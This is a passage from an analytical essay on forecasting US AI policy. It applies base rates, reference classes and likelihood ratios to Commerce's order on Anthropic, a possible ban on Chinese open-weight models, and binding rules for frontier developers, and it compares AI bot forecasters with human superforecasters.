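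A poorly matched reference class probably explains part of the 55% forecast in May 2025. By then there had been four major expansions of chip or model controls in 2.6 years, which gives a 65% chance of another in the next eight months. But only the Diffusion Rule and the October 2023 rule clearly applied to more than one country. Counting just those two gives 44%, and counting the Diffusion Rule alone gives 29%. The forecast lay between the rate for any tightening and the rate for the kind RAND would accept. This explanation is consistent with the numbers but can't be confirmed, because nobody recorded which cases the forecasters had in mind.

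### Language models as forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions. In a Metaculus tournament from January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The combined forecast of a team of the best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals' combined forecast, where zero means a tie. The 95% range was −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

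Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The bot team was also slightly weaker on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), the form that most policy questions take. Combining a few good bots helped, but adding dozens of weaker ones made the forecast worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on those questions, the first AI to do so. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their performance for the comparison.

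Both tests mix policy with subjects such as share prices and car deliveries, so their overall scores can hide a weakness on abrupt policy changes. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sensible advice for most questions. But if it led a bot to forecast a 5% chance of a crackdown when the true chance was 12%, the bot would be underrating the risk by more than half. Its expected Brier score would be only 0.005 worse per question, too little to notice in a tournament.

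FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, used its system to make forecasts about the June order. It guided the system through four possible explanations for the order: politics (52% likely), worry about foreign access (30%), an honest mistake (10%) and a real danger in the model itself (8%). The system forecast each outcome under each explanation, and the company weighted the results.

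On 23 June the median forecast for Fable 5's return to Americans was 9 July, a fair estimate that was eight days later than the actual date. FutureSearch gave foreign customers about a 5% chance of regaining access by 1 July and thought they might not regain it in 2026 at all, but they regained it on the same day as everyone else. The 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

FutureSearch was reassured that the system forecast Americans' return before foreigners' under all four explanations, even though it forecast each group separately. But every forecast came from the same system, drew on much the same news, and assumed that lifting the foreign ban would be the government's hardest concession, so their agreement is weak evidence for that assumption. When FutureSearch (2026) ran a simpler version that asked the system directly for a date, it gave 2 July, which was almost exactly right, though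 one accurate date is no reason to prefer the simpler method.

AI forecasts about what would happen next differed even more. FutureSearch put the chance of a comparable order against another leading AI company by the end of 2026 at 12%. Two automated traders estimated 57% and 70% for Manifold's broader question, which also covers Anthropic's other models and partial restrictions. The difference in wording must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

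### How many questions would settle it

Suppose the true chance of a tightening is 12% on every question, and one forecaster always says 12% while another always says 2%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by an average of 0.10² = 0.01 per question. The difference on any one question depends on whether the rare event happens, and its standard deviation is about 0.065. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error after about (2 × 0.065 ÷ 0.01)² = 169 questions.

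The platforms have asked fewer than a dozen questions on US controls over AI models and computing. These were not independent, since three of the six in the table concern the same dispute over Fable 5. With eight independent questions and a 12% chance of tightening on each, there would be no tightening 36% of the time, and in those cases a forecaster who always said "no change" would get a perfect score.

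## How to forecast AI governance when policy moves in jumps

Anyone who extrapolated in late May 2026 from the trend in US policy on AI models would have predicted more deregulation. President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's 2023 AI order and dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. In December 2025 he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (AGORA, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In May 2026 he pulled a draft order on AI because it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

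All four steps went the same way, and in sixteen months the federal government had imposed no binding rule on AI models. Extrapolating from that record would predict no rule in the next month either. The order Trump signed on 2 June seemed to confirm this forecast. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

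The trend line failed because it tracked only policy, not the pressure to change it. The news site NOTUS reported that the administration had changed its tone a few weeks earlier, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed intelligence officials with its ability to find software vulnerabilities. If a government acts only when pressure passes a threshold, its policy record stays flat until the jump, even if pressure is building.

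The forecaster had also chosen a series that favored the forecast. The same administration had tightened chip controls three times by May 2026, so it was not generally averse to sudden restrictions.

Even a good forecast in May would have put only about 12% on such an order within a year, but extrapolating the trend was a mistake because it left no room for one. Checking the trend every two months would not have exposed the mistake, because Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the policy institute Chatham House, criticized this "recurring flip-flopping", which a comparison of policy in May and July would have missed.

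### The method as one sequence

1. State the question: the deadline, the legal acts that count, and how to treat borderline cases.
2. Choose reference classes, including cases in which the government did nothing.
3. Set a rate and convert it into a probability for the period.
4. Adjust for the regime, meaning whether the government is currently permissive or restrictive.
5. Weigh the warning signs by multiplying the odds.
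6. Allow for reversal before the deadline.
7. Spread the probability over measures of different sizes.

A forecaster should count each fact only once. If a trade truce has already lowered the forecast in step 4, an official's reassuring remark about the truce should not lower it again in step 5.

### Chinese AI models: stating the question

Many American companies run Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and use on their own servers. The question is whether, by 31 December 2027, the US government will restrict private companies' use of them.

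The forecast resolves yes only if a signed law, or an issued rule or order, stops private companies from using, hosting or newly obtaining the open-weight models of at least one leading Chinese developer. A general ban does this across the economy. A procurement ban, which stops federal agencies from buying or using the models, needs separate treatment because part of one already exists.

The defence law for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, with case-by-case waivers, and orders intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) explains that the ban also covers contractors, but only in their work for those agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization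 Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* accordingly classes it as a rule for government rather than the private sector. The procurement question should therefore ask about a ban that also covers civilian agencies, since the narrower ban is already law.

Additions to the Entity List can also mislead forecasters. Commerce has listed Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, but the company's model weights remain publicly available because a listing restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Another listing should count only if Commerce says it covers using the models.

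### Technology already in use: a reference class

The closest precedents are American restrictions on Chinese or Russian technology that people were already using. For each, the years are counted from the first prominent official warning to the first measure that restricted supply to private buyers in general.

| Technology | First warning | General restriction | Years | Years to a government-wide procurement ban |
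|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei network equipment | October 2012, House committee report | November 2022, no approval for new equipment | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| Kaspersky antivirus software | May 2017, intelligence chiefs' testimony | June 2024, ban on sales and updates | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| TikTok | October 2019, senators' letter | April 2024, law requiring a sale or a ban | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Connected vehicles | February 2024, Commerce inquiry | January 2025, rule on future models | 0.9 | None |
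| Chinese drones | August 2017, Army order to stop using them | December 2025, no approval for new models | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Lenovo computers | May 2006, State Department limits on its own use | None | 20.6 so far | None |
| FaceApp, a Russian photo app | December 2019, FBI letter | None | 7.0 so far | None |
| WeChat | August 2020, order blocked in court and later withdrawn | None | 6.3 so far | None |
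| Chinese AI models | January 2025, Navy warning on DeepSeek | None | 1.9 so far | None |

Huawei's 10.1 years is longer than the 6.6 years in the export control cases because the 2019 listing restricted sales to Huawei, while this table covers purchases from it.

In all five restricted cases, the government targeted new supply. Huawei was the only case in which it also made some private users, mainly small phone companies that received federal subsidies, remove equipment they already had. A general ban on Chinese models would probably work the same way, by stopping American cloud companies and download sites from offering them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that downloadable weights would make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

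The restriction on connected vehicles came fastest, probably because few Americans drove Chinese cars. The restriction on Chinese drones, which police forces and farmers relied on, took more than eight years. This fits the idea that dependence on a technology raises the threshold for restricting it.

The nine rows contain five restrictions in 66.8 years of exposure. The base-rate formula gives an 8% chance of a restriction in the 13 months to the end of 2027, calculated as 1 − (66.8/67.9)^5.5. Dropping the four rows without a restriction would raise the estimate to 17%.

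### Adjusting for the regime

All five restrictions came after the start of 2022. The government gained a broad power over foreign technology in American supply chains only in 2019, and Commerce took several years to use it. Since January 2022, there have been five events in 27.2 years of exposure, a rate of 19%. That window probably overstates the rate a little, because it is easy to choose a starting date after seeing when the events happened.

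The truce with China is a reason to expect less tightening. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* attributes the decision to hold off partly to a wish to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. But the government restricted drones two months into the truce, and the remote-access rule came out on the day Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

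If the truce has a two-thirds chance of holding through 2027 and halves the risk while it lasts, the forecast is 2/3 × 9.5% + 1/3 × 19%, or 13%.

### The committee chairs' report and other signs

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the findings of a seven-month inquiry, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They compared Chinese AI models with Huawei equipment and DJI drones. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they wrote that in each case "the warning came early. The response came far too late."

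If they are right about the history, their warning is weak evidence about the next 13 months. Their most relevant proposal is also narrower than a general ban. It would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure functions, and is one of the 12 recommendations listed in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a general ban seems high enough.

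The chairs have new evidence on the security risk. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July, British and American government evaluators found the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, well below those of other frontier models. By September, an American developer was reporting that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That makes the risk less theoretical, but no known incident has yet forced the government to act.

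Officials have tried to restrict Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four efforts in 2025: Entity List additions, a security advisory, an executive order making companies liable for breaches, and draft supply-chain rules. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. In summer 2026 officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on cloud companies dealing with the models' developers, then retreated after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

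Some opponents of a ban have since left the government, so the record is an imperfect guide to the next attempt, and a ratio of 0.7 allows for that.

Companies' dependence on Chinese models is the main obstacle to restricting them. Airbnb's Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company pays the Chinese developers, so there are no payments for sanctions to block. Some competitors also oppose a ban. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not support one.

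Carriers and drone users also depended on the products being restricted, so the reference class already reflects some of the difficulty of imposing controls. The adjustment should cover only the extra difficulty of restricting a free file, and 0.7 is a rough guess at it.

| Step | Ratio | Odds | Probability of a general ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the regime adjustment | | 0.149 | 13% |
| Committee chairs' report | 1.2 | 0.179 | 15% |
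| Failed attempts in 2025 and 2026 | 0.7 | 0.126 | 11% |
| Dependence and difficulty of enforcement | 0.7 | 0.088 | 8% |

As another check, the Jeffreys estimate after five failed attempts is an 8% chance (0.5/6) that the next one succeeds and a 15% chance that at least one of the next two does. The 2025 efforts overlapped, however, so they amount to fewer than four independent failures.

### A federal procurement ban

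A procurement ban is much more likely, because it requires less from everyone involved. In three of the precedents, a government-wide ban followed a military ban, after 0.7 years for Huawei, 3.0 for TikTok and 6.4 for drones. Chinese AI models have been at the military stage for 1.9 years, counting from the Navy's warning. These waits total 12.0 years and produced three government-wide bans. At that rate, the chance of one for Chinese AI models by the end of 2027 is 26%.

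Two signs point towards tighter controls. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that on 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop all federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The committee chairs then made a similar recommendation. Inside the administration, procurement rules also remained an option after the summer's retreat. An official quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called limits on Chinese models "an access and procurement fight" that was still being negotiated.

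The signs reflect the same fears about the same models, so they aren't independent, and a combined likelihood ratio of 2 is fairer than multiplying their individual ratios of 1.5. This raises the odds from 0.35 to 0.70, a probability of 41%, which is best rounded to about 40% because the inputs are rough. Treating the signs as independent would give 44%.

The FIREWALL Act will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless members attach it to a bill that passes. The annual defence bill is the obvious choice. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027. According to Zhou, the Senate text names ten Chinese developers and covers models derived from theirs, but it applies only to the Pentagon. If negotiators don't widen it, members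 could try again with the next defence bill, which is due in December 2027, just before the deadline.

### Reversal and size

These figures are for a signed law or an issued rule, which may not be in force on 31 December 2027. Two of the five broad American export controls collapsed within about four months, and Trump declined to enforce the TikTok law for a year. If a general ban has a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that one is in force falls from 8% to about 5%. Agencies have rarely dropped procurement bans, but a ban signed in December 2027 would not yet bind them. If two-fifths of the 40% chance of a procurement ban comes from that month's defence bill, the chance that one is in force at the end of the year is 0.6 × 40%, or 24%.

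Some restrictions fall between a procurement ban and a general ban. When Congress restricted Huawei, it also barred agencies from contracting with any company that used Huawei equipment, even in unrelated business. Only one of the four procurement bans in the table (25%) went that far, and the current bills do not, so half that rate, 12.5%, is a reasonable estimate. The resulting probability is 40% × 12.5%, or 5%. Another 5% covers rules for critical infrastructure, limits on cloud hosting, or the proposal in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* to make market access depend on safety tests, but no reference class supports this figure.

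| Largest new measure by 31 December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Wider Pentagon ban only | 38% |
| Government-wide procurement ban | 28% |
| Restriction on some private companies or uses | 10% |
| General ban | 8% |

The last two rows add up to 18%, which is the answer to the original question. The procurement row is below 40% because the table records only the largest measure, and a government that restricted private companies would probably ban the models in its own agencies too. The split between the first two rows assumes a 70% chance that some version of the Senate's Pentagon clause becomes law.

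The weakest step is the regime adjustment, because one truce is almost no evidence of how long truces last. Starting from 8% instead of 13% would lower the probability of a general ban to 5%, and starting from 19% would raise it to 12%. The friction ratio is the next weakest step, and without it the probability would be 11%. The choice of unrestricted cases comes third, because nobody keeps a list of official warnings that weren't followed by restrictions, and someone who remembered five more of them would get a lower rate.

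### Binding rules on frontier developers

The same sequence applies to forecasting whether the US will impose standing safety rules on companies that build the most capable models, but several inputs change. Export control law lets Commerce act overnight against foreign access. It does not obviously let Commerce make an American company run safety tests to protect American users, so a standing rule would probably require an act of Congress. One candidate is the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

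Part of the industry also wants rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed too. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying their content.

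The president's AI task force, newly formed in early October 2026, has 120 days to do its work, so its recommendations should come around the end of January 2027. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that a fixed set of rules could have unintended consequences.

Voluntary schemes have led to binding measures before. Seven companies made safety commitments to Biden in July 2023, and his order that October added mandatory reporting. The voluntary vetting of 2 June 2026 came ten days before the order against Anthropic. After that order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the vetting "not voluntary at all" in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Trump revoked Biden's order after fifteen months, and Commerce withdrew its order against Anthropic after eighteen days.

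The accord could also replace legislation. If the companies keep their promises, officials who dislike regulation can point to a working alternative. Kupor and others argue that outside audits and reports to company boards already carry serious consequences under securities law, so the commitments may gain some legal force without a new law.

While nothing goes wrong, the accord lowers the pressure for a law. But its layers of controls, along with whatever the task force recommends, would give Congress a starting point, so after a serious incident it could act far more quickly than if it began from nothing. Scandals have moved policy fastest when a draft already existed. The accord therefore makes a small, gradual law less likely and a sudden one more likely.

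Suppose the chance of a federal law by the end of 2027 is 10%, and the chance of a standing executive rule is 6%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.94, or 15%. If all six companies have outside evaluators in place when the task force finishes, a likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers this to 12%. If a serious incident follows the task force's recommendations, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to 26%. All these inputs are judgements, which the forecaster can revise when the 120 days end. The estimate excludes another temporary order against a single model, which has a base rate of 17% to 28% a year.

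### Objections to the method

Five restrictions are too few to show that 8% is a better forecast than 5% or 12%, but they do support a ranking. Under any reasonable choice of inputs, a procurement ban is several times more likely than a general ban, which is enough for a company deciding whether to keep Chinese models out of its government products. Someone who rejects the calculation because there is too little data still has to act on some probability, usually one based on fewer cases that they haven't listed.

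Forecasts can also change what they predict. Zhou expects procurement rules to make government suppliers rely less on Chinese models. If companies moved away from those models because they feared a ban, fewer would fight one, and it would become easier to impose. Publicity can instead make a ban less likely. News of the possible ban in July 2026 preceded the industry's outcry and the government's retreat. A private forecast has no such effect, and a little-traded market has hardly any. A widely reported forecast from an official body might affect the outcome, so its publishers should say whether they assumed that companies and lobbyists would react.

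The objection about the president is more serious, because the period to the end of 2027 falls within one administration and Trump has reversed himself on AI within days. Four of the five general restrictions came under Biden, but counting only Trump's second term gives a similar forecast. One event (drones) in 8.4 years of exposure implies a 17% chance over the same 13 months, close to the 19% for the whole period since 2022. The agreement is partly luck, since it rests on one event, but I see no reason in it to discard the broader record. Dependence on one person does justify wider uncertainty and quick updates when the president's advisers change. Any forecast beyond January 2029 also has to average over the possible next presidents.

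### When a plain trend is better

Trend models work well where governments make many small changes. Between 2018 and 2024, BIS added to the Entity List every 35 days on average, so a forecaster could expect about 2.6 updates in a 90-day quarter, usually between one and four. Using a reference class of crackdowns would only have made that forecast noisier. State legislatures pass many AI laws each year, and Commerce now reviews new models from several companies before release. Extending past counts forward is a sensible start for forecasting both the laws and the reviews.

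When events are frequent, a break in the trend also shows up quickly, as BIS's pause after October 2025 did within months. A break is harder to detect when events are rare, because long quiet periods are normal. The sixteen months before June 2026 would probably have been quiet whether the risk of an order was 1% a year or 20%.

Some series need both approaches. Assigning a probability of a few per cent to a measure on the scale of the Affiliates Rule hardly changes the median forecast of new Entity List names, but such a measure can account for most of the expected number of companies affected.
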